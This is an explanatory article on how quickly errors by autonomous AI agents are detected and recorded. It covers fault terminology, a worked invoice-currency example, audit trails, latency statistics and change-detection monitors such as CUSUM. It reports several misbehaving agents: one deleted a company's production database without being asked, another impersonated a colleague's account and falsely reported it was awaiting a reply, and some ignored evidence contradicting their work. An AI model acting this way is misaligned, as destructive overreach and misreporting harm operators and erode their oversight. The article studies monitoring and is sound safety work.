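# Detection latency and audit trails for errors by autonomous AI agents

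## What happens between an agent's error and its repair

Detection latency is the time between an error and its discovery by a person or a monitoring program. It matters for autonomous AI agents because they write to databases, send messages and move money, often with nobody watching each step. The damage from a mistake depends partly on how long work continues on top of it. It also depends on records, because people who want to undo the damage have to find out what the agent did and what was there before. They can do so only if somebody arranged in advance to record it.

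### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it, such as a web browser, a payment system or a company's files. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, builds the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model writes, returns the results and keeps the state of the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

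In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. They found that in 26 runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating model. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A *trajectory* is the time-ordered sequence of one run's states (x), actions (a) and observations (o), written x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on. A state covers the agent and its surroundings, and an observation is what comes back from an action. The agent receives the observations but has only partial access to the states, and the two can disagree. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run with a message that the flight is booked. Someone has to check the booking database to find out whether it contains a reservation.

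### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between errors, faults and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or suspected cause of an error. A *failure* is the event in which the system's service stops being correct, so that a user or another system receives something wrong.

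In a hypothetical case, a firm that keeps its books in euros has an agent enter suppliers' invoices in the ledger. A Swedish parts wholesaler changes its invoice template, and amounts that used to be marked SEK are now marked only "kr", which is also the abbreviation for Danish kroner. The agent's instructions don't cover this ambiguity, and it books the first new invoice, for 40,000 kr, as Danish. At 0.09 euros to the Swedish krona and 0.13 to the Danish krone, the ledger now shows a €3,600 bill as €5,200.

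The missing rule is a fault. It had been there for months, and Avizienis and colleagues would call it dormant until the new template activated it. The wrong ledger entry is the error, and the failure comes the next morning, when the firm pays the supplier too much. If a clerk had overwritten the entry on Monday afternoon, the error would not have led to a failure. Many errors never reach anyone outside the system. Others cause further errors. The firm's cash forecast adds up the ledger, so a wrong entry makes the forecast wrong, and then any plan based on the forecast is wrong too.

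### From onset to notice

An error has seven moments, from its start to the end of its repair. Only the invoice case has an eighth event, the payment run at 06:00 on Tuesday.

| Moment | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The state first becomes wrong | Monday 09:14. The agent books the first invoice in Danish kroner. |
| First available evidence | Something within reach of the agent or its operators contradicts the wrong state | Monday 09:15. The ledger software's reply includes the supplier's usual currency, SEK. The agent goes on to the next invoice. |
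| Alert | A person or a program signals that something may be wrong | Tuesday 16:30. An automatic budget check emails a shared mailbox: spending on this supplier is well over forecast. |
| Recognition | Someone able to respond understands that the alert or anomaly is an error | Wednesday 10:05. An accountant reads the email, opens one of the invoices and sees the mistake. |
| Containment | The error stops spreading | Wednesday 10:20. She suspends the agent's access to the ledger and holds the next payment run. |
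| Recovery | The stored state is right again, or as nearly right as repair can make it | Wednesday 15:40. She has corrected 64 entries and rerun the cash forecast. |
| Notice to those affected | People outside the repair learn what went wrong | Thursday 09:00. The firm asks the supplier for its money back and tells its bank that the last forecast was wrong. |

By the time of the alert, the payment run had settled 31 of the invoices, averaging 40,000 kr each, and the firm had overpaid by €49,600. Correcting the ledger does not recover that money, so the firm needs a refund, a new action that offsets the overpayment.

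The accountant contained the error 15 minutes after she understood it. Nearly all the delay came before that, with more than 31 hours between onset and the alert and another 17 and a half while the email sat in the mailbox. The detection latency is therefore 31 hours if an alert counts as detection, and 49 if a person has to understand the error. Onset can be just as hard to define when no single step is clearly the first wrong one.

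Actual agents show the same gaps. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and found that in 68 of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. A language model annotated the runs and no human checked its labels, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the gap between 68 and seven is wide.

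An alert does not guarantee a sensible response either. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a harness that attached a warning to suspect tool results. The agents' stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, but they still tended to give a number, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short addition to the prompt, allowing the answer "cannot be determined", reduced that to 18.2%. In the table's terms, the alert did not lead to containment under the original prompt, apparently because nothing in the instructions made stopping an acceptable outcome.

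The whole sequence can also happen within a single task, with no person involved. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) marks onset, recognition and recovery separately in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent looking up flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types an airport code into it at step 4, recognizes the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in the dataset without outside help. In 172 of those 725 cases, the annotators could find no point of recognition; the agent carried on and the error went away.

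### Loud and silent errors

A *loud error* announces itself when it occurs, through a crash, an alert or an immediate complaint. A *silent error* produces none of these.

The most publicized recent example is from April 2026, when PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the company's entire production database with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Early accounts said the backups were deleted too, and the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss. But in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,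 Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway later recovered all the data.

Detection latency hardly mattered in that incident. The loss of a production database is obvious without a monitor, and no human reviewer could have intervened within nine seconds. The outcome depended on whether a copy of the data survived. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, but the API the agent used carried it out immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

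The wrong-currency error follows the opposite pattern. The first bad entry does almost no harm and takes a minute to fix. Two days later, the error has reached 64 entries, a payment run and a forecast the bank already has. It also becomes harder to see as it spreads, because the forecast contains a total in euros and no trace of the ambiguous "kr". Latency therefore matters mainly for silent errors, because their damage keeps growing until someone notices them.

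Language models can complicate detection by turning an error into fluent text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug saved a web server's error page to a store of collected material. A language model later analyzed that material and wrote up a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed. Wu calls this kind of fault *fail-plausible* and argues that it is worse than an ordinary undetected fault because the user receives a convincing false report instead of a gap that might have raised suspicion.

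*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks and broke one tool call in each faulty run. Some calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others succeeded but returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had broken nothing, though some of those reports were justified because the test environments produce errors of their own. Telling the agent to check each result did not help. Stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, and their detection rates may differ.

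Conventional monitoring has a similar blind spot. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in software that routes requests to several model providers, attributes it to a mismatch between web infrastructure and agents. Web infrastructure treats each request as self-contained and counts it as a success if a response comes back, but an agent's work depends on an accumulated history. A bug that garbles this history can therefore leave every request appearing successful. The catalog is deliberately small and includes only two silent failures, so it is better evidence for this explanation than for how common such failures are.

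The term "silent failure" can mislead here, because Avizienis and colleagues use it for a system that stops delivering any output. Their relevant terms are *latent error*, an error that has not been detected, and *unsignaled failure*, a failure that reaches the user without a warning.

### Three kinds of record

Once the accountant knows that something is wrong, she has three questions, and each calls for a different record.

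To learn what happened, she needs an *audit trail*, a record of who did what, when and with what authority, complete enough to reconstruct events. From it she can list every invoice the agent booked since Monday morning and see which permissions it used. The agent's own summary can't replace this trail because, as Kraishan points out, the record of what an agent did is the log of its tool calls, not the prose around them.

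To learn what changed, she needs a *version history*, a stored sequence of changes to a file or dataset that lets her rebuild earlier versions. With it, she could see the cash forecast before and after the first wrong entry affected it.

A *snapshot* is a dated copy of a whole state at one moment. If the firm copies its ledger every night, Sunday's copy is the *last clean snapshot*, the most recent one from before onset. Restoring it would remove all 64 errors, along with every correct entry made between Monday and Wednesday.

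### What is different about agents

Some of what happens after an agent's error is new, even though a human clerk could also have misread "kr" and companies have had bad data for as long as they have kept books.

Abdelwahab writes that agents on Railway's platform work faster than human users, take more turns, and act with a looser connection to what someone asked for. At PocketOS, the agent made a deletion nobody had requested while working on something unrelated. He adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway ran the interface that carried out the deletion, so it has some interest in emphasizing the agent's role, but the unused evidence in Wang and colleagues' trajectories also supports his account.

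When an ordinary program sends a payment request and gets no reply, it can safely resend the identical request, because the receiving system recognizes the repeat by an identifying key and ignores it. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection is weaker with agents because the model writes the second request anew, perhaps with a different description or date format. A key that the harness computed from the first version may then not match, in which case the firm pays twice. Retrying, a common repair, can therefore create a new error in a system the firm does not control. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions and sent communications as irreversible and calls for monitoring while the agent runs, since a later check cannot stop them.

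Finally, an agent's state includes what its entries mean. A database can verify that an entry is complete and that nobody has tampered with it, but these checks don't show whether the entry is correct. The invoice booked in Danish kroner passes both because DKK is a valid code and the stored amount is exactly what the agent entered. Finding the error requires comparing the entry with the invoice itself or with what the firm knows about its supplier.

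Wang and colleagues describe a stranger case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The account name was well formed and the message had been sent, but the agent wrongly believed it had asked Alex, and no integrity check tests for that. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still under the wrong name.

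## How detection latency is defined and measured

Detection latency is the time of detection minus the time of onset. The difficulty is deciding which moments count as onset and detection. In the invoice case, latency ranges from 10.5 to 49 hours, depending on whether onset is the wrong entry or the wrong payment, and whether detection is the alert or the accountant's discovery of the mistake.

### When an error begins

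An error could begin with the first wrong belief, the first wrong action or the first harm. In the invoice case, the first two fell within the same minute, but the harm came almost 21 hours later, with the payment run. Harm is a poor starting point, even though it is often the easiest of the three to date. An error caught before it caused harm would have a negative latency, and latency figures would leave out the hours when a repair would have taken almost no effort.

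Onset is the moment the state first becomes wrong. This includes the agent's own state, so a wrong belief counts even before the agent acts on it. Beliefs are hard to date because an agent may not write them down. Duan and colleagues place onset at the first recorded occurrence of an error, so their latencies may be too short if the agent went wrong earlier without leaving a record.

Detection latency often differs depending on whether it is measured from the first wrong belief or the first wrong action. Wang and colleagues studied 88 failed runs in which human annotators had marked a "decisive" step, meaning the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. They separately located the earliest step at which the state went wrong. These were the same step in 40 runs. In 37, the wrong state came first, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained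 the assumption that the decisive step acted on. In most of the other 11, the marked step was a real error that the agents later repaired.

An action can also become wrong after the agent takes it. Onset is then the moment the facts changed, regardless of when anyone learned of it. Suppose an agent books a train for a Friday meeting, and two days later the client moves the meeting to Monday. The ticket matched the calendar when the agent bought it, so onset is when the client moved the meeting. If the client had moved the meeting before the booking, in an email nobody had opened, the ticket would have been wrong from the start.

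Measured latency also depends on how errors are counted. The accountant corrected 64 entries, all caused by one missing rule. The latency is 49 hours if they count as one error, but averages about half that if they count as 64 errors spread evenly over the period, because the agent made the last ones shortly before she looked. A workable rule from Duan and colleagues is to count repeated failed attempts at a repair as part of the original error, and a recurrence after a confirmed repair as a new one.

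### When an error counts as detected

A monitoring program should be judged by the time it takes to issue an alert, since it can't control whether anyone reads it. Measuring how long the firm was exposed requires a later endpoint, recognition, which is when someone able to respond understands the problem. If nobody acts on an alert, the latency to the alert may be a few seconds while the latency to recognition grows indefinitely, so a published latency means little without its endpoint. Reading the alert is a weak endpoint because a person can read it and learn nothing.

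Wu gives the example of an evening digest that failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider, but each layer of software had stripped out part of that explanation before it reached the user. Wu counts the failure as silent because the user never received anything they could act on, and concedes that others might classify two or three of the study's 22 incidents differently.

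Expressions of doubt are harder to classify. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29. In 14 more, an agent only voiced uncertainty, such as by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. Counting those 14 would raise the detection rate from 31% to 45%, but the higher rate would not reflect better outcomes, because no response in any run fully removed the wrong state.

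An agent may correct its own error without leaving an identifiable detection time. Duan and colleagues found no point of recognition for 172 self-corrected errors. These errors have a duration but no detection latency, and the study leaves them out of its recognition times. Even when the agent recognizes its mistake, the operator may not learn of it, and the fault can produce the same error in the next run.

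An outsider sometimes notices an error before the firm does. If the Swedish wholesaler's bookkeeper had spotted the overpayment at noon on Tuesday and written to the firm the next morning, the bookkeeper would have known about the error for most of a day while the firm kept booking invoices in the wrong currency. The firm's detection latency ends only when the message reaches a person who understands it and can respond. Wu argues that incident reports should state both how long a failure was silent and who noticed it. In the system Wu describes, the user found about 70% of silent failures by reading the output.

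### Tokens, steps, hours and external effects

The unit used to measure detection latency matters as much as the start and end points. The table compares the invoice error with the "Alex Turner" run, where the first mistake was renaming the account.

| Unit | "Alex Turner" run, until it ended | Invoice error, until recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Under 22 minutes | 49 hours |
| Agent activity | 81 turns of waiting | Up to 64 wrong ledger entries |
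| New external effects after the initial mistake | One message to the wrong colleague | 31 payments and a forecast sent to the bank |

The two errors are about equally long when measured by agent activity, but the invoice error lasted more than 130 times as long in clock time and led to 32 further external effects, compared with one for the other error. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the whole "Alex Turner" run, which contains 98 agent actions but only two external changes.

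Measuring latency in *tokens*, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, helps estimate how much computing an agent uses before an error is detected, but it is a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues note that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. Switching to a wordier model would increase the latency in tokens without changing anything in the business.

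Measuring latency in steps suits a monitor that checks an agent while it runs, but each harness defines a step differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, the median distance from the origin of an error to its visible symptom was 18 steps in one multi-agent system and five in another. A typical run lasted 33 steps in the first system and nine in the second, so both distances are a little over half a typical run. The study gives no comparable distance for a third group, whose logs number lines instead of steps.

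Latency in hours can be compared across systems and reflects what customers and regulators experience, but it includes time when the agent was idle. The number of external effects before detection comes closest to measuring harm, although a plain count gives a payment and a calendar invitation the same weight. For deployed agents, hours and external effects are probably the most informative pair, with steps added when the monitor works inside the run.

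### Containment, recovery, dwell time and deadlines

Time to contain and time to recover are usually measured from the moment of detection. In the invoice case, containment took 15 minutes and recovery took about five and a half hours. In Wu's experience, detecting a silent failure takes ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

The security industry measures detection latency as *dwell time*, the time an attacker spends inside a network before someone finds evidence of the intrusion. The most widely cited figures come from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The medians for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers were each 122 days. The victim organization was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of investigations.

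Dwell time is an imperfect guide to agents' errors because attackers hide on purpose and the figures cover only intrusions that someone found and asked Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant (2026) attributes the higher median to attackers who stay hidden for longer, often in network devices that lack standard monitoring. The median would also rise if defenders uncovered an unusual number of old intrusions. It can also be impossible to tell when an intrusion began. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organizations that kept their logs for 90 days.

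Legal deadlines usually measure the time from detecting a problem to reporting it, rather than the time taken to detect it. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires an organization to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. A company that overlooks a breach for a year and reports it two days after finding it has met the deadline.

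### Why averages mislead

Operations teams often average these intervals over all their incidents. *Mean time to detect* is the average detection latency, and *mean time to resolve*, or MTTR, is the average time until an incident ends. Dark Reading's *Why mean time to repair no longer serves* traces MTTR to manufacturing, where wear and tear on simple devices made repair times fairly predictable.

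In *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) presents a public database of nearly 2,000 software incident reports from 660 organizations and calls MTTR unreliable. According to InfoQ, 53% of the incidents ended within two hours, while a minority lasted far longer. Detection delays also seem to vary widely. Silent failures in Wu's system lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, so the criticism of MTTR probably applies to mean time to detect as well.

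*Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) models one company's incident durations with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. Half of the simulated incidents end within 70 minutes, and 5% last more than nine hours. The distribution's mean is about 153 minutes, which is longer than nearly three-quarters of incidents, so the mean does not describe a typical incident.

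The mean is also too unstable to show trends. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) drew 25 simulated incidents a month from a single distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average started below five minutes, rose to about 12, drifted down again and then jumped in the twelfth month. A manager would read these swings as real changes in performance, although the underlying distribution stayed the same. Davidovič's Google report, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, reached the same conclusion from simulations and real incident data.

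The critics disagree about what to do instead. Benninghoff would keep duration data but replace the mean with the *geometric mean*, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives extreme values less weight. In his simulation, 100 incidents before a change and 100 after it were enough to detect a halving of durations in 97% of trials. Detecting a 10% improvement almost as reliably took 4,000 incidents before and 4,000 after, which a company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect. He concludes that duration data are most useful when many organizations pool them.

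Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. A sample mean describes a stable process, but an incident is by definition a moment when the system is not stable. This objection seems especially strong for agents, because an operator may replace the model or rewrite the harness several times a year, so an annual mean would combine data from several different systems.

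Averages can also create perverse incentives, as de Vesine and Luck warn in a talk on incident metrics. A team could lower its mean time to detect by logging hundreds of trivial errors that it catches within seconds, without detecting its worst errors any sooner.

### Errors nobody has found

Even a better average would leave out the errors that nobody has detected. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) planted corrupted content in agents' inputs, so the onset of every error was known. One automatic check detected 218 of the corruptions (46%), 215 of them within one step. Latency looks almost perfect when only detected errors are counted, but the median across all errors is undefined because the check missed more than half of them.

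Duan and colleagues' recovery times have the same limitation. Agents on web tasks corrected 66 of their 201 errors themselves, and the median correction took three steps. The other 135 were still uncorrected when the recording ended, so the median describes only the third that were easiest to correct.

Statisticians call an observation *censored* if the error is known to exist and to have gone undetected for at least some period, such as ten days. An observation is *truncated* if it is absent from the data because nobody knows the error exists. Wu calls the study's latencies right-censored, but an incident list that includes only discovered failures is strictly a truncated sample. Standard methods can correct for censoring, but truncation is much harder to correct for because the list contains no information about delays longer than the period it covers.

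For errors that someone knows about, the appropriate summary is a *survival curve*, S(t), the probability that an error is still undetected t days after onset. The usual way to estimate it, the *Kaplan–Meier method*, multiplies together the share of errors that escape detection at each successive time:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of errors still undetected and under observation just before a given time, d is the number detected at that time, and the product runs up to time t.

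Suppose a firm plants ten errors in a test ledger, plants ten more eight days later, and counts the results two days after that. It has observed the first batch for ten days and the second for two.

| Days since planting | Undetected and under observation | Detected that day | Share still undetected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 65% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 65% × 10/13 = 50% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 50% × 3/5 = 30% |

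Five errors from the second batch leave the calculation after day two because they were observed for only two days. The 12 detected errors have an average latency of 2.25 days, but the curve shows that 30% of all errors go undetected for more than a week. The area under the curve up to day ten gives an average of at least five days for all errors.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors a check has missed. If a check catches a share p of the planted errors and finds n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is n/p. Suppose a reviewer opens the 200 most suspicious of 1,000 ledger entries and finds 12 of the 20 planted errors and 30 real ones. The check caught 60% of the planted errors, so the ledger probably contained 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, of which 20 remain undetected.

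Those 20 are among the 800 entries nobody opened, so the error rate in those entries is 2.5%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general formula for the error rate among unreviewed items as π(1 − R)/(1 − b), where π is the original error rate, R the share of errors that the review catches and b the share of items it covers. Here that is 0.05 × 0.4/0.8, or 2.5%, assuming the reviewer recognizes every error in the entries she opens.

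The estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, p is too high and the estimate of remaining errors is too low. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants several kinds of error in scientific manuscripts, from a changed number (a 2.25-fold speed-up becomes 2.5-fold) to a reversed conclusion. Another approach reuses real mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 defects back into each software requirements document, using defects that people had originally made or found later in development.

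Planting errors also reveals checks that do nothing. In Wu's system, 67 automated checks had run empty code for months and reported success every time. The operators found out when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check, and the check did not fail. Mean time to detect would not have revealed the problem, because a check that catches nothing adds no latencies to the average. In a live system, the operator must keep a list of every planted error and remove them all before anyone acts on them.

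### Comparing two independent reviewers

A second method requires no planted errors. Two reviewers search the same work separately and compare their lists. Suppose A finds 40 errors, B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B has found half of A's errors. If B finds half of all errors, B's 30 are half of the total, which must be 60:

N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together A and B have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so an estimated ten remain. Ecologists use this calculation, the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, to count animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again. Takamatsu and colleagues trace its use in software inspection to 1992. They use Chapman's refinement, (41 × 31/21) − 1, which here gives 59.5 errors in total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs just three totals: errors found only by A (20 here), only by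 B (10) and by both (20).

The estimate depends on independence, meaning that B must be as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. Two similar models can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the work contains 100 errors, and 40 of them depend on a convention that neither model knows. If the models search independently among the other 60, their lists can still contain 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common. The estimate is then still 60, so the reviewers expect ten more errors when 50 remain.

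Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

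Exam answers only indirectly show what reviewers overlook in an agent's log, and the models in that study are now old. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, including with vendors' higher-tier models. Buying the second reviewer from another company therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. It might be better to pair a model that reads the agent's log with a program that compares the ledger with bank statements, because the two rely on different evidence.

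False alarms make the estimate too high. If six of B's 30 findings are not errors, the correct calculation is 40 × 24/20 = 48, with only four errors left to find. Takamatsu and colleagues saw this effect when they used a text search to find which parts of a computer-checked proof depend on which others. Only 81.8% of the matches were real, and the two-list estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers concentrate on different kinds of error, because fewer of their findings overlap.

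These biases can't be detected from the lists alone, but planted errors can be used to test for shared blind spots. If A misses eight of 20 planted errors and B misses ten, they should both miss about four of the same errors if they are independent (8/20 × 10/20 × 20). If they both miss the same seven, the two reviewers are not independent, and the real number of remaining errors is probably higher than the estimate from their lists.

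## Why faster detection brings more false alarms

A monitor can catch errors sooner if it raises an alarm on weaker evidence, but normal work sometimes produces such evidence too, so false alarms become more frequent. *Quickest change detection*, the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off, began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Halme and Koivunen's *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Its central result is a lower limit on detection latency, which depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept and how much evidence each observation provides.

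### Observations before and after onset

The theory starts from a sequence of observations, such as one measurement for each action an agent takes. The observations follow one probability distribution, f₀, before onset and another, f₁, from onset onward. After each observation, an alarm rule either raises an alarm or waits, based only on the observations so far.

Suppose the firm in the invoice case had a program that checked whether each amount booked for the Swedish wholesaler was above the usual range. When the agent uses the right currency, 10% of amounts are above the range because some orders are large. When the agent books Swedish kronor as Danish kroner, every amount is 44% too high and half of them are above the range. A single high amount is therefore only weak evidence of an error, and the evidence gets stronger if more high amounts follow soon after.

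Two numbers measure how well an alarm rule works. The *mean time between false alarms*, γ, is the average number of observations before the rule raises an alarm when no error occurs. The *expected detection delay* is the average number of observations from the start of an error to the alarm. This delay can depend on when the error begins and on the observations just before it, so *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) uses the worst-case expected delay to compare rules.

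Both numbers are measured in observations, not hours. If γ is 1,000 actions and an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, its operator will get about five false alarms a day.

### A lower bound on delay

An observation is evidence of an error if it is more likely after onset than before. A high amount is five times as likely after onset (50% against 10%), and an ordinary amount is 0.56 times as likely (50% against 90%). The natural logarithms of these ratios, +1.61 and −0.59, are scores that can be added across entries. After onset, half the amounts are high, so the average score is about 0.5 per entry.

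This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D. It measures how much evidence of the change a typical observation provides after onset. If observations look the same before and after onset, D is zero.

The floor follows from a short argument. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when it sees a pattern that is k times as likely after onset as in normal work. Normal work will still produce that pattern 1/k as often. To keep false alarms down to about one per γ observations, k has to be about γ, so the scores have to add up to about ln γ. Each observation after onset adds D on average, which gives

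delay ≥ ln γ / D

With D = 0.5 and one false alarm per 1,000 actions, the floor is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 actions. Allowing only one per 10,000 raises the floor to about 18. If the agent in the invoice case made its 64 wrong entries at an even pace, the 14th came on Monday evening and the 18th about three hours later. Either alarm would have come before Tuesday's payment run.

When the evidence is good, reducing false alarms therefore adds fairly little delay. Making them ten times rarer adds fewer than five actions. Weak evidence adds much more, since halving D doubles the delay. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) simulate noisy measurements whose average rises by a tenth of their standard deviation. The change is invisible on a plot, and the alarm comes about 500 observations after it.

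The bound is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and γ has to be counted in actions. An operator who wants false alarms in at most 1% of runs, each 1,000 actions long, can allow only about one false alarm per 100,000 actions. At D = 0.5, that raises the lower bound on the delay to about 23 actions. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a similar bound for runs of fixed length, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

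### The CUSUM rule, step by step

Walter Shewhart's early control charts raised an alarm whenever the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. In the invoice example, that would mean a false alarm every ten entries. The statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 to accumulate evidence instead. His *CUSUM* rule (short for "cumulative sum") adds each new score to a running total W, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

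Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + scoreₙ), with an alarm when Wₙ ≥ h

Setting the threshold h to ln γ guarantees a mean of at least γ entries between false alarms. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is about 6.9. In the following run, the agent starts using the wrong currency at entry 5.

| Entry | Amount | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 3 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 0.43 |
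| 4 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 0 |
| 5 (onset) | High | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 6 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 7 | High | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 8 | High | +1.61 | 4.24 |
| 9 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 3.65 |
| 10 | High | +1.61 | 5.26 |
| 11 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 4.67 |
| 12 | High | +1.61 | 6.28 |
| 13 | High | +1.61 | 7.89 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the ninth wrong entry, earlier than the average of about 14, because six of the nine amounts happened to be high.

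The reset matters because normal work lowers the total by an average of 0.37 per entry in this example. Without a reset, 100 correct entries would leave the total near −37, and the agent would have to make about 70 wrong entries to bring it back to zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches the lower bound on delay as false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides later proved that, for any γ, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the designer knows both distributions.

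### Shiryaev's price on delay

Instead of fixing the rate of false alarms in advance, an operator can weigh them against delay. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, looked for the rule with the shortest average delay at a given probability of false alarm. The same problem can be written as minimizing a total cost:

cost = probability of a false alarm + λ × expected delay

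Here λ is the cost of one unit of delay divided by the cost of one false alarm. If a false alarm wastes €200 of an accountant's time and each further wrong entry costs €10, λ is 0.05.

Shiryaev's rule requires an estimate of how often errors begin. After each observation, it updates the probability that an error has started, and it raises an alarm once that probability passes a threshold. If the probability is 10%, for example, a high amount multiplies the odds by five and raises the probability to about 36%. A higher λ lowers the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, an alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false, provided the assumptions hold.

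Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the best rule practically ignores the observations when they carry much less information than the estimate of how often errors begin. It instead raises an alarm after a fixed time, which amounts to a scheduled review.

A constant λ also gives the tenth wrong entry the same weight as the first. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's version, in which the penalty for delay grows exponentially, as it might when one failure sets off others. The best rule is then a CUSUM with a small constant added to every score. If each further observation multiplies the penalty by 1.1, the constant is ln 1.1, or about 0.1.

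### How fast monitors detect hallucinations

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared this floor with the performance of actual monitors. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 texts, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination. Onset is the first hallucinated token in a text.

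Hallucinations in this collection suit the theory because they begin abruptly and last for a while. The chance that the next token is hallucinated is about 0.4% after a faithful token and 91% after a hallucinated one, so the average hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens.

The monitors received 33 measurements per token, including the probability that the generating model had assigned to it and an estimate of whether the text followed from its source. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the floor is ln 100/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The monitors were much slower:

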